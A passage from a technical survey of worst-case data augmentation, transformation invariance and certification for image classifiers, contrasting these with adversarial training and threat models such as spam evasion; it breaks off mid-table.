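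The worst-case loss needs a search at every step, because the worst copy changes as the weights change. Once the program has found that copy, it updates the weights on that copy alone, as in the convex version. Researchers have used several searches:

- Grid search tries every combination of a few values per parameter. Five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles give 775 copies of each image. This is feasible for testing a finished network, but in training it would multiply the time by a factor of hundreds.
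- Worst-of-k draws k random transformations and trains on the one with the highest loss. With k = 10, this takes ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each, so training takes roughly six times as long.
- Gradient search treats the angle and the shifts as variables, computes how the loss changes with each, and moves them uphill in small steps.

Worst-of-k training minimises an objective between the average loss and the worst-case loss. For the rotating point (2, 1) and w = (1, −1), the highest hinge loss among ten random angles is about 0.89 on average, compared with an average loss of 0.27 and a worst-case loss of 1.09. Random draws often miss bad transformations that are rare. If a network fails on 20% of the allowed transformations of an image, ten draws include a failure 89% of the time, but only about 10% of the time if it fails on 1%.

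### Fine-tuning on the worst affine transformation

*Adaptive Data Augmentation for Image Classification* (Fawzi et al., 2016) gives a small example of why the choice of copies matters. The training set has two images, a centred vertical line and a centred horizontal one. A linear classifier adds up the brightness of the pixels on the vertical line and subtracts the brightness of those on the horizontal line. Moving the vertical line up or down hardly changes its score, because most of the line still covers the same pixels. Moving it sideways takes it off those pixels, and the score drops sharply. Sideways copies are therefore useful for the vertical line and vertical copies for the horizontal line, while the other copies add almost nothing. Searching for the copy with the highest loss finds the useful ones.

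Fawzi and colleagues applied this to affine transformations, which have six parameters and include shifts, rotations, scaling and shearing. They limited each parameter to between −0.25 and 0.25 and searched as follows:

1. Start with the original image.
2. Compute the slope of the loss with respect to each of the six parameters.
3. Change the parameters in the way that should raise the loss most according to these slopes, but change none of them by more than 0.05.
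4. Repeat until the search has taken five steps.

They solved the third step as a linear program. With these limits, the solution is to move each parameter by the full 0.05 in whichever direction raises the loss.

A convolutional network was first trained on the original images, then fine-tuned with each image having a 30% chance of being replaced by its worst-case copy. A comparison network got random affine transformations within the same limits instead. The training data were 500 MNIST digits per class and Small-NORB, a set of images of three-dimensional objects in five categories.

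| Training | Test error, MNIST | Test error, Small-NORB | Invariance score, MNIST | Invariance score, Small-NORB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 1.84% | 6.80% | 1.62 | 0.26 |
| Random transformations | 1.58% | 6.49% | 1.68 | 0.29 |
| Worst-case transformations | 1.03% | 4.02% | 1.98 | 0.36 |

The invariance score measures how large a transformation has to be before the network changes its answer, so higher is better. Random augmentation barely raised it. On MNIST, the network made 103 errors on 10,000 test digits (1.03%) with worst-case augmentation and 158 with random augmentation, a difference too large to be due to chance. Worst-case augmentation also matched the elastic deformations of Loosli and colleagues (1.04%), which suit digits in particular, but a method that learned the deformations of each class from data did better (0.84%).

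The two methods don't use equal computation, because each worst-case copy takes five extra forward and backward passes. Fawzi and colleagues also don't report accuracy on randomly or worst-case transformed test images. Their results show higher accuracy on the original test images and tolerance of larger transformations, but not how often at least one allowed transformation causes an error.

### The gap between average and worst-case accuracy

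Engstrom and colleagues measured this with rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width and height. In the worst-case measure, they counted a test image as correct only if the network classified all 775 copies in the grid correctly. They tested on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and on ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

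| Data and training | Ordinary images | Random transformation | Worst in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.31% | 94.23% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, random augmentation | 99.53% | 99.35% | 95.79% |
| MNIST, worst-of-10 | 99.48% | 99.37% | 97.32% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, random augmentation | 90.02% | 90.92% | 58.90% |
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 | 91.34% | 92.35% | 69.17% |
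| ImageNet, standard | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet, random augmentation | 65.96% | 68.60% | 32.90% |
| ImageNet, worst-of-10 | 76.14% | 73.19% | 52.76% |

Random augmentation trains the network on the average loss over transformations. On CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy on random transformations by 30 points, to about the level for ordinary images. But 41% of the test images still had at least one transformation that the network got wrong. Since the network was wrong on only 9% of random transformations, it must fail on roughly a fifth of the transformations of those images on average. Training on the average loss puts little pressure on the network to remove such failures.

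Worst-of-10 training recovered 10 more points of worst-case accuracy than random augmentation on CIFAR-10 and 20 more on ImageNet. It was also more accurate on ordinary images in both datasets. The 10-point drop in ordinary accuracy after random augmentation on ImageNet is odd. The scarcity of untransformed photographs in training doesn't seem to explain it, because worst-of-10 training also used only transformed copies and its ordinary accuracy didn't fall.

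Rotations and shifts reduced accuracy more together than separately. The standard CIFAR-10 network got 66% right under the worst shift, 25% under the worst rotation and 3% under the worst combination. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the test with a black border around each image, so that nothing moved out of the frame, and the standard network still got only 7% right, so lost image content doesn't explain the failures. A network trained on rotated images with black corners did much worse when the corners were filled with mirrored pixels, and vice versa, so the invariance a network learns depends on how the program draws the rotated image. Mixing the two kinds of corners during training fixed this.

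Two changes raised accuracy further. The first was to train on a slightly wider range of transformations than the one used for testing, with rotations of up to 40 degrees and shifts of up to 4 pixels. This raised worst-of-10 accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69% to 71%. The second, which needs no new training, was to classify several randomly transformed copies of a new image and return the most common answer. Together, the two changes raised worst-case accuracy to 82% on CIFAR-10, and the best ImageNet result was 56%. For a network trained without rotations, voting raised accuracy only from 3% to 8%.

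### Why gradient search misses the worst rotation

Engstrom and colleagues also compared the searches on finished networks. A lower accuracy here means a stronger search.

| Search | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, random augmentation | ImageNet, standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary images) | 92.62% | 90.02% | 75.96% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 62.69% | 85.92% | 63.12% |
| Worst of 10 random draws | 20.13% | 79.92% | 47.83% |
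| Grid of 775 | 2.80% | 58.92% | 31.42% |

Trying ten random transformations did far better than taking 200 gradient steps. Gradient steps usually work well when a search can change every pixel separately, because the many local maxima of the loss have similar values and it hardly matters which one the search reaches. When the search could vary only an angle and two shifts, Engstrom and colleagues found many local maxima with a low loss, and on MNIST also large flat regions where the gradient gives no direction. The angles that fool a network often form several separate intervals. A gradient search that starts at 5 degrees and stops at a local maximum at 8 degrees, where the network is still correct, will miss a failure at −22 degrees, but a random draw may find it.

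Grid search is practical because there are only three parameters. An affine transformation has six, and trying 31 values of each would produce almost 900 million copies per image. None of the other search methods comes with a guarantee.

### Penalising the change in the output

Training on the worst copy asks for a correct answer there, but it doesn't ask for the same answer as on the original. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, added this requirement as a penalty. Their objective is

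loss + λ · (largest difference between the outputs for x and for a transformed copy x′),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. One version measures the difference by the squared distance between the scores. Another uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose there are two labels, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.99 on the original and 0.70 on the copy. Both answers are right and the ordinary loss on the copy is 0.36, but the KL penalty is 0.78. If the probability were 0.3 on both, the penalty would be zero although both answers are wrong, so training still needs the ordinary loss.

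This is the worst-case counterpart of the squared change in output that Leen derived from training on copies. Yang and colleagues justify it with two theorems. Suppose every image belongs to exactly one transformation set, such as all versions of one handwritten 4 tilted between −10 and 10 degrees. If the network's output varies within the set, the worst-case loss counts the worst output for every member. Giving all members the best single output can only lower the loss, so the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss is invariant on each set, if the network is flexible enough to represent it. By the second theorem, if the tilt carries no information about the label, this classifier also has the lowest ordinary loss, so improving worst-case accuracy doesn't have to reduce ordinary accuracy.

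Both theorems assume unlimited data and sets that don't overlap. In practice, an image's position within its set is unknown. To cover all tilts from −10 to 10 degrees, the search must extend 20 degrees in either direction from each image, so a digit already tilted by 10 degrees can be rotated to 30. Training over this wider range minimises an upper bound on the loss in the theorems, and may include copies the designer didn't mean to allow.

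The experiments used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house numbers from street photographs. They used the same limits on rotations and shifts, and the same grid of 775 copies, as Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments.

| Training | SVHN, ordinary | SVHN, worst | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.48% | 18.85% | 92.11% | 9.52% |
| Random augmentation | 93.97% | 82.60% | 89.93% | 58.29% |
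| Random augmentation with KL penalty | 96.23% | 90.92% | 89.47% | 73.22% |
| Worst-of-10 | 96.03% | 90.35% | 91.76% | 71.17% |
| Worst-of-10 with KL penalty | 96.13% | 92.71% | 90.41% | 77.47% |

Yang and colleagues do not report accuracy on random transformations. The penalty improved worst-case accuracy in every comparison, and training on one random copy with the penalty did slightly better than training on ten copies without it, and took much less time. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes, a penalty on the squared distance raised worst-case accuracy from 38% to 49%. These figures somewhat overstate the penalty's benefit, because Yang and colleagues chose λ by its worst-case accuracy on the test images. However, training with the penalty did better than training without it over a wide range of λ, so this choice probably accounts for only a small part of the gain.

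The ordinary accuracies partly agree with the second theorem. House numbers in photographs are often tilted, and the penalty and the worst-of-10 search both improved ordinary accuracy on them. CIFAR-10 objects are mostly upright, and ordinary accuracy fell by 1.7 points with both the search and the penalty. Some of that loss is avoidable, since training on the originals along with the worst copies gave 93.44% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, higher than standard training, and 68.14% in the worst case.

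Gradient search was a weak test, as Engstrom and colleagues had found. It missed the worst copy often enough that one network scored 88% against it and 78% against the grid, so evaluating with it will greatly overstate how robust a network is. Surprisingly, it was still useful in training. Five gradient steps combined with a KL penalty led to the highest worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10, 78.93%, though without a penalty they did slightly worse than ten random draws.

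Yang and colleagues also used one network to estimate the angle and shift and another to classify the straightened image. Worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 83% to 84%, higher than with any of the penalties. But that version applied the small transformation left after straightening to the original image, which a classifier in use doesn't have. When they straightened the transformed image itself, accuracy was 43% to 45%, because each rotation cuts off part of the picture.

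### When augmentation is a poor use of an invariance

Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, asked how close augmentation comes to the best possible use of a known invariance. They counted how many labelled examples a learner needs to bring its error on ordinary inputs below ε when it picks a classifier from a fixed class. The VC dimension of the class is the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. A learner that knows nothing about the invariance needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the VC dimension divided by ε.

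Shao and colleagues mostly assume that the transformations form a group, such as all rotations by multiples of 10 degrees. The transformed versions of an input then make up its orbit, and different orbits don't overlap. If some classifier in the class correctly labels all natural inputs and all their copies, one labelled example determines the labels of its whole orbit. The relevant dimension for augmentation therefore counts at most one input per orbit. Suppose a class can produce every possible labelling of the 36 rotations of each of 100 upright images. Its VC dimension on these images is 3,600, but the dimension relevant to augmentation is 100.

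Even so, augmentation isn't always optimal, because it applies the invariance to training inputs but not to new ones. Let the inputs be the numbers from 1 to 100 and their negatives, and suppose that changing the sign of a natural input never changes its label. Every classifier in the class gives label 1 to exactly 50 of the positive numbers and label 0 to everything else. A natural input with label 1 would break the invariance, because its negative has label 0. So all natural inputs have label 0, and a learner can infer this without any training data. A learner that uses augmentation must still pick a classifier from the class, which labels 50 positive numbers as 1. Suppose the natural inputs are the 50 positive numbers that the true classifier labels 0, and the learner has seen 25 of them. If it picks at random among the classifiers that fit, it mislabels about a third of the natural inputs.

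The optimal method of Shao and colleagues instead checks, for each new input, which labels could be constant over its orbit. They see this as some justification for methods that adapt a classifier to the inputs it receives in use. Voting over rotated copies of a test image also uses the invariance of the new input, but much more crudely.

Augmentation can also do harm. Suppose the natural images show land birds on land and water birds on water, the transformations swap the backgrounds, and the class contains only two classifiers, both of which use only the background. One of them is right on every natural image, and a single labelled example is enough to find it. After augmentation, each bird appears on both backgrounds with the same label, so both classifiers are right on exactly half of the data and the learner cannot choose between them. To avoid this, the learner has to keep track of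 which images are originals.

A deep network is probably flexible enough to classify the swapped images by the shape of the bird, in which case the harm disappears. The example also depends on measuring error only on natural images. A designer who expects to see ducks on lawns would want neither classifier.

The theory doesn't settle whether to train on random or worst-case copies. If a classifier fits every copy perfectly, both objectives are zero, and the theorems apply equally to both. Most of the results on augmentation also don't cover the transformation sets used in the experiments, because rotations of up to 30 degrees don't form a group. Shao and colleagues left open what the right guarantee is for augmentation with such sets.

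### Augmentation or a network with built-in symmetry

A designer can also build the symmetry into the network. A network is equivariant to a transformation if transforming the input transforms its internal features in a matching way. Convolutional layers are equivariant to shifts, since moving the image moves the features by the same amount, and other layers extend this property to rotations. Averaging the final features over all positions or angles gives an invariant output.

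Yang and colleagues tested a network with built-in equivariance to quarter turns, shifts and mirroring. On CIFAR-10 it got 93% of ordinary images right but only 17% in the worst case. Adding random rotations to its training raised worst-case accuracy to 72% and kept ordinary accuracy at 93%. An ordinary network trained with random rotations and the KL penalty got 73% and 89%. The built-in symmetry didn't match the test, because a network that handles a turn of 90 degrees exactly may still fail at 17 degrees. Similarly, *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that an architectural change to build in shift invariance made networks much more robust to shifts but not significantly more robust to rotation or scaling.

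The case for building a symmetry into the network is stronger when the task has exactly that symmetry. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared transformer networks on predicting how rigid bodies interact, a problem whose physics is the same in every orientation. Equivariant networks learned more from the same number of examples, but ordinary networks with augmentation closed that gap when they trained for long enough. At every amount of computation tested, however, the equivariant networks performed better.

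Other comparisons give mixed results, partly depending on the task. *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (2025) cites one study that found no advantage for equivariant networks in image classification, and another in which they clearly beat augmented networks at segmenting spherical images (labelling every pixel). Larger models and data sets narrowed that gap but did not close it. In segmentation the output has to rotate with the image, which is harder to learn than an output that stays the same. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) cites research in which large networks with enough augmentation matched equivariant ones at classifying spherical images.

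The amount of training data also affects how augmentation compares with equivariance. In *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025), the error of an equivariant network predicting molecular properties fell faster with more data than that of the augmented version of the same network, but the augmented version was sometimes more accurate when data was scarce. *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter* (2026) found that augmentation improved every ordinary network in a small physics task, but the equivariant networks still did better.

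Augmentation leaves a network only approximately symmetric. *SEIS* (2026) reports that training with affine transformations raised a measure of equivariance inside image classifiers from about 0.45 to 0.62. The average of many networks is closer to exact symmetry, and in theory an infinite ensemble trained on fully augmented data is equivariant in expectation. A penalty can also bring a single network closer to symmetry. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) penalises the distance between the weights and the set of exactly equivariant weights, and in a small experiment this produced equivariant networks without restricting the layers in advance.

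Augmentation remains the natural starting point for photographs and digits, where the invariance holds only over a limited range of angles. *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers* (2025) calls augmented training a core, hard-to-beat baseline for handling affine changes. Building the invariance into the network better suits the exact symmetries of physics and chemistry, especially when computing time is limited.

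### Certifying a whole range of angles

A grid search can prove that a network fails on some transformation, but not that it succeeds on all of them, because a failure may lie between grid points. When Yang and colleagues refined their grid from 775 to 7,500 transformed copies of each image, the worst-case accuracy of a network trained with the worst-of-10 method on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.35% to 68.28%.

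Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe a method that covers every angle in a range. They work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and want to verify networks that detect the runway during landing. Their method, Super-DeepG, builds on an earlier one called DeepG and works as follows:

1. Rotate the image by a sample of angles from the range and record the brightness of each pixel.
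2. For each pixel, fit a straight line in the angle that lies on or below all the sampled values, and another that lies on or above them.
3. Calculate how fast the gap between the true brightness and each line can change, and move the lines apart far enough that the brightness can't cross them between samples.
4. Pass the band between the lines through the network, layer by layer, to get a lower and an upper bound on the score of each label. If the lower bound for the correct label is above the upper bounds for all the others, the network is right at every angle in the range.

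The allowance in the third step shrinks with the width of the range. If the gap can change by at most 0.1 per degree, a program that checks the middle of each interval needs an allowance of 0.1 for a 2-degree interval and only 0.025 for a half-degree interval. Splitting the range therefore makes the certificate more precise, but the program must repeat the calculation for each piece.

The semidefinite programming machine also covered a whole trajectory, but it used a polynomial approximation, so it could be wrong on the real rotated image. The band in Super-DeepG contains every real rotated image, but also images that no rotation produces, so the check can fail for a network that is right at every angle. A failed certificate is therefore inconclusive, whereas an error at a grid angle proves that the network is wrong there.

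DeepG was precise but slow, because it solved a separate optimization problem for each pixel and refined its bounds one step at a time. Cohen and colleagues replaced both procedures with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate in parallel, and report speed-ups of up to 526 times at equivalent precision. They also report significant certification results on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, for networks without special training against rotations. Each certificate covers only one image, so the program must repeat the whole calculation for every new photograph.

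## How a known invariance differs from an optimizing adversary

An optimizing adversary is an opponent who searches for the input that makes a given classifier fail. The standard defence is adversarial training, which finds a harmful change to each training example and trains on the changed copy. This looks just like training on the worst transformation, and mathematically it is. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, choose the network's weights to minimise the average over examples of

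maximum over δ in S of loss(x + δ, y),

where δ is a list of changes to the coordinates of x and S contains the changes that the opponent may make. Teo and colleagues minimise the average of the highest loss over the transformed copies s(x). Setting s(x) = x + δ turns one objective into the other, apart from the penalty on ‖w‖².

Training for a known invariance and adversarial training can take the same form. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes training on the worst output of G(x, δ), a known model of how inputs vary. This is training on the worst rotation if G rotates x by the angle δ, and ordinary adversarial training if G(x, δ) = x + δ. Mądry and colleagues trace objectives of this form back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

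The formula is therefore the same for a known invariance and an adversary. The convexity proof and column generation work the same way whatever the designer's reason for choosing the set. The two cases differ in what the set represents and in what happens after training.

### Who fixes the set

Teo and colleagues use a set of transformations that leave the label essentially unchanged. The designer knows this from understanding the task and can check it by looking at some transformed examples. Mądry and colleagues instead use the set to describe how much power the adversary has to manipulate the input. The designer may be wrong about that power even with a perfect understanding of the labels, because it is a fact about another person.

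Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, distinguish attackers by what they can submit:

- a given input with changes that nobody can notice;
- a given input with any changes that preserve its content;
- any input that looks genuine to a person;
- any input that carries the required content, such as malware that still works;
- any input at all.

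A transformation set starts from an existing example, so it can describe an attacker who must alter a given input but not one who composes a new input. Even an attacker who starts from a given input may change it more than the designer expects. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a boxing match and must get past a program that recognises the broadcast. He can crop the picture or film a television screen, because his viewers will tolerate obvious changes. Other tasks have no opponent. When a machine sorts mail, for example, the slant of the handwriting varies, but almost never because the writer wants to confuse the machine.

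Most adversarial training uses a norm ball, which contains every change smaller than a limit ε. Size can mean Euclidean length, the largest change to any coordinate, or the number of changed coordinates. Mądry and colleagues use the largest change to any pixel as an approximation of what looks similar to people, and call better measures of similarity an important direction for future work. Gilmer and colleagues object that defences of this kind mostly address abstract games unrelated to any specific security concern. A norm ball is easy to define and search, but it isn't based on knowledge of the labels or study of a real opponent.

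### One angle or every coordinate

The shape of the set of allowed changes matters as much as its origin. Rotating an image traces a curve, whereas a norm ball around an image of 784 pixels allows 784 independent changes. For a linear classifier with weight vector w, a small rotation by θ radians changes the score by about θ(w·t), which depends only on the component of w along the tangent vector t. An opponent who can move the image x by a distance ε in any direction can lower the score by ε‖w‖, which depends on all the weights. If the opponent can instead change every pixel by up to 0.1, and each of the 784 weights has a size of 0.05, the score can fall by 3.9.

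We can see the difference by giving the rotating point (2, 1) a third coordinate that rotation does not change. Let x = (2, 1, 0.1) have the label +1, and let w = (2, 1, −40) with b = 0. The score of x is 4 + 1 − 4 = 1. The tangent vector is (−1, 2, 0), so the slope of the score along the rotation is −2 + 2 = 0, and the tangent penalty is zero. After a rotation by θ, the score is 5cos θ − 4.

| Change to x | Distance moved | Score |
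|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Rotation by 20 degrees | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 3.16 | −4 |
| Third coordinate raised by 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Third coordinate raised by 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.20 |

The classifier's label stays the same under a rotation that moves x by 0.78, but it flips when the third coordinate is raised by just over 0.025, about 1/31 of that distance.

An SVM without a constant term learns exactly these weights from two examples, x and (2, 1, 0.15), the second with label −1. The examples differ only by 0.05 in the third coordinate, so the SVM has to use that difference to change the score from 1 to −1.

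Constraining the whole trajectory of x doesn't remove the weakness. If x must score at least 1 at every angle from −20 to 20 degrees, the shortest solution is w = (2.44, 1.22, −47.4). Raising the third coordinate of x by 0.029 still flips its label. The negative example becomes slightly easier to flip, since its third coordinate now has to drop by only 0.021 instead of 0.025.

Whether this sensitivity is a fault depends on the true label of a point such as (2, 1, 0.13), which the designer can't infer from knowledge of rotation. The two examples are only 0.05 apart, so no classifier can get both right and ignore all changes of up to 0.03 in the third coordinate. If the third coordinate determines the label, the classifier should be sensitive to it. If the difference between the two examples is an accident of the training data, an opponent can exploit the sensitivity.

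A rotation of 90 degrees also flips the label, and the score reaches zero at about 37 degrees. The method works as intended, because the designer allowed only rotations of up to 20 degrees. But an adversary who can rotate the input by any angle won't stop at that limit.

An image network can also be invariant to the transformations its designer chose and still be vulnerable to other changes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which a gradient search changed each pixel by up to 16/255 of the brightness range to make a network give a particular wrong answer. The network kept that answer about 95% of the time under the random augmentations used in its training, so the invariance applied to the wrong answer as much as it would to a correct one. Classifying several augmented copies and taking the most common answer would therefore do little against this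 attack. But about 86% of a second group of adversarial images, which rarely transfer between networks, returned to the original label under the same augmentations.

### Training examples and new inputs

The constraints in all these methods apply at the training examples, but a classifier in use receives new inputs. The classifier w = (2.44, 1.22, −47.4), for example, has a margin of at least 1 along the whole permitted trajectory of x. Suppose a new input at (1.6, 0.8, 0.1), which is 0.45 away from x, has the true label +1. The classifier labels it correctly with a score of 0.15, but the predicted label flips after a rotation of about 14 degrees, and at 20 degrees the score is −0.15. The constraints at x don't cover this input, and training included no others that do.

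A dense training set narrows the gap, because most new inputs then lie near some constrained example, but it gives no guarantee. *Training or Architecture?* (2021) argues that training on transformed inputs can never make a network provably invariant. It proposes orbit mapping, which replaces each input with one fixed representative of all its transformed versions. In the three-coordinate example, the program could rotate every point until its second coordinate is zero and its first is positive, so x becomes (2.24, 0, 0.1). Any classifier applied afterwards is invariant to rotation at every input, including new ones. The method adds almost no computation, and for rotations of three-dimensional point clouds the invariance is exact. Rotating an image requires interpolating between pixels, which introduces small errors. Orbit mapping over all angles also makes a 6 the same as a 9, and it does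 not protect the third coordinate.

Adversarial training has the same gap. Mądry and colleagues point out that a small adversarial loss guarantees that no allowed attack succeeds, but training measures this loss only on the training images. They therefore attacked their networks on test images, and accuracy against their strongest attacks was over 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10. Cohen and colleagues avoid the gap by certifying each new image separately.

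### Who chooses last

The virtual-example method fixes the changes to the inputs before training or draws them at random during it. Worst-case training chooses changes to increase the current classifier's loss. An adversary can wait until training is over and choose changes to make the final classifier err.

Gilmer and colleagues explain why the order in which the attacker and defender act matters. If the attacker's procedure doesn't depend on the defender's model, it defines a distribution of inputs, and the defender can collect samples and train on them, as with natural variation. If the attacker can see the model first, there is no fixed distribution to learn.

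Suppose the designer has only two classifiers, one that fails when an image is darker and one that fails when it is lighter. If an attacker has to commit to darker images first, the designer can pick the classifier that handles them. But an attacker who chooses after the designer can always pick the change that makes the classifier fail. Random augmentation prepares a classifier for changes that don't depend on its weights, such as natural changes in lighting.

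Worst-case training simulates an attacker who moves second, but it covers only the attacks its search finds. For norm balls, Mądry and colleagues ran gradient search from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjecture that an attacker who uses only gradients won't find much better attacks, though they acknowledge that isolated worse cases may exist. They compare this limit to the assumption in cryptographic security proofs that an opponent has limited computing time. For rotations and shifts, Engstrom and colleagues showed that gradient search misses many failures that a simple grid search finds, so an attacker using a grid could defeat a network that had looked robust.

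An attacker's later choices also depend on what it knows about the network, whereas the tilt of a digit does not. The attacker may have the network's weights, or may only be able to submit inputs and read the answers. The networks of Mądry and colleagues classified more than 95% of MNIST images and more than 64% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when the attacker had no direct access to the network.

### A spammer who can leave the set

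The spam filter of Teo and colleagues lies between the two ideas. They describe spammers who try to outwit filters, which is adversarial behaviour, but they treat the spammers' changes as an invariance under multiplying up to K word counts by factors between l and u. Training on the worst email these changes could produce made the filter clearly more accurate.

Limiting the number of changed words is a sensible start. Gilmer and colleagues criticise most limits on attackers as unrealistic, but they make an exception for earlier work on spam that realistically justified a limit of this kind. However, the word-scaling set leaves out much of what makes a spammer an adversary.

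A known invariance leaves out the attacker's costs. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) explains that a game between attacker and defender needs a set of actions and a cost function for each side. With the best settings of Teo and colleagues, K = 10 and u = 8, a spammer can repeat ten words eight times each at no cost, even if nobody would read the result. He can't change an eleventh word at all, although it would take him a few seconds. A real spammer needs people to understand the advertisement and respond, so he would avoid some edits that fool the filter and make others outside the set despite their cost.

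An adversary's goal also needn't be the exact opposite of the defender's. In the example from *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, someone who wants to enter a secure building gains nothing if a face-recognition system mistakes him for another stranger. It has to mistake him for a person with access. Training on the highest loss treats all errors of equal loss as equally useful to the adversary. The spam loss even uses the rewording that makes each legitimate email look most like spam, although legitimate senders try to avoid looking like spam. This is reasonable for an invariance, since ordinary writers also vary their word counts. Against an adversary, it wastes some of the classifier's capacity, because no one is trying to make legitimate email look like spam.

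A spammer can also make changes that the set leaves out. Suppose that, after training, even the worst permitted version of a spam email scores 1. Word scaling can't add new words to the email, but the spammer can. If he finds a word with a weight of −0.3 and adds it four times to that version, the score falls to −0.2 and the email gets through.

A spammer can respond to the filter. If it blocks one message, he can reword it or write a new advertisement that no training email resembles. The designer can retrain on the new messages, but the spammer can then change them again. Teo and colleagues tested their filter on a fixed set of emails, none of them written in response to it. Their result is good evidence that the filter handles changes in vocabulary better, but it doesn't measure how long the filter would keep working against someone trying to evade it.

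### What counts as success

A designer who uses a known invariance usually wants fewer errors on ordinary inputs. Burges and Schölkopf judged their shifted support vectors by the error on the standard MNIST test images. A remaining failure at some rare angle hardly affects that error, but it can matter a great deal against an adversary. If a network fails on one permitted rotation in a hundred for every image, it classifies 99% of randomly rotated images correctly, but none when an adversary chooses the rotation.

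The table compares the methods on these points.

| Method | Who fixes the set | Shape of the set | When training picks the changes | What it covers at a training example | Usual measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual examples | Designer, from knowledge of the labels | A list of copies | Beforehand, or at random during training | The copies | Accuracy on ordinary inputs |
| Tangent penalty | Designer, from knowledge of the labels | Directions without a range | Beforehand | Very small transformations | Accuracy on ordinary inputs |
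| Trajectory constraints | Designer, from knowledge of the labels | A curve with one or a few parameters | No choice, since all points count at once | Every point on the approximate curve | Accuracy on rotated digits, in the 2003 test |
| Convex worst-case loss | Designer, sometimes with an opponent in mind | Any set that a program can search | During training, against the current classifier | The whole set, if the search is exact | Accuracy on ordinary inputs |
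| Adversarial training | Designer, as an estimate of an opponent's power | Usually small changes to every coordinate | During training, against the current network | Changes no worse than those the search finds | Accuracy under attack |

None of the five methods can force an opponent to stay inside the set, but they differ in how well they protect the classifier if the opponent does stay inside it.

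### When invariance makes attacks easier

Making a classifier ignore harmless changes can make it less resistant to harmful ones. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two images of d pixels. Both are grey (0) except for one white dot (+1) in the first and one black dot (−1) in the second.

If the dots are in the same place, a linear classifier can put all its weight on that pixel, and each image is at a distance of 1 from the decision boundary. Suppose the classifier must also give the same label wherever the dot is. If w has length 1 and b is 0, the white dot's score at pixel i is wᵢ, which is also its distance from the boundary. For every position to be at least m from the boundary, each of the d weights must be at least m. Their squares add up to 1, so d·m² can't exceed 1, and m is at most 1/√d. For an image of 28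 by 28 pixels, the largest possible distance falls from 1 to 1/28, or about 0.036. The best classifier weights all pixels equally, so it can use only the image's total brightness. An opponent can then flip the white dot's label by making every pixel slightly darker, which a person would hardly notice.

Singla and colleagues proved a similar result for a simple type of infinitely wide convolutional network, and also tested real networks. On MNIST, they trained networks that differed only in the amount of padding around the image, which controls how shift-invariant the network is. The share of images that kept their predicted label after a random shift ranged from about 15% to 98% across these networks, and the more invariant networks were less robust to attack. On ImageNet, AlexNet was less shift-invariant and more robust than newer networks, but this is weaker evidence because AlexNet differs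 from them in many other ways.

Invariance doesn't always reduce robustness. In an experiment on artificial data, Singla and colleagues measured how far an attack had to move an input to change a network's answer. With 50 random vectors in each class, the distance was 0.033 for a shift-invariant network and 0.113 for a fully connected one, which has no built-in invariance. With 50 sine and cosine waves in each class, the invariant network was more robust, with a distance of 0.272 compared with 0.129. The shifted copies of a random vector spread over all 2,000 input dimensions, whereas every shift of a wave is a combination of one sine and one cosine. Singla and colleagues tentatively conclude that invariance reduces robustness when the shifted copies of the two classes come closer together.

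Slope penalties can also make a network more vulnerable to small changes in the worst direction. Xie, He and Fang (2026) prove this for penalties on colour changes in *TaFD*. To separate the classes, the gradient (the list of the loss's slopes in all input directions) has to be large enough along some useful direction u. If the gradient must also be zero along the tangent vectors of the colour changes, only the part of u perpendicular to them can help. The gradient then has to be longer, so a small change in the worst direction raises the loss more.

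The geometry is the same in the earlier example of an invariant hyperplane, with (2, 1) labelled +1 and (1, 2) labelled −1. The two scores must differ by at least 2, so w·u must be at least 2, where u = (1, −1) is the difference between the points. The shortest such w has length 2/‖u‖ = 1.41. If the slope along t = (−1, 2) must be zero, only the component (0.4, 0.2) of u remains, with length 0.45, and the shortest w has length 4.47. The boundary is therefore only 0.22 from each point instead of 0.71. The invariance does not lengthen w if u is already perpendicular to the tangent vectors, and a weaker slope penalty lengthens it less than an absolute constraint.

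Xie and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-100 against adversarial colour changes and adversarial pixel changes.

| Training method | Accuracy under pixel attack | Accuracy under colour attack |
|---|---|---|
| RAMP | 25.5% | 2.9% |
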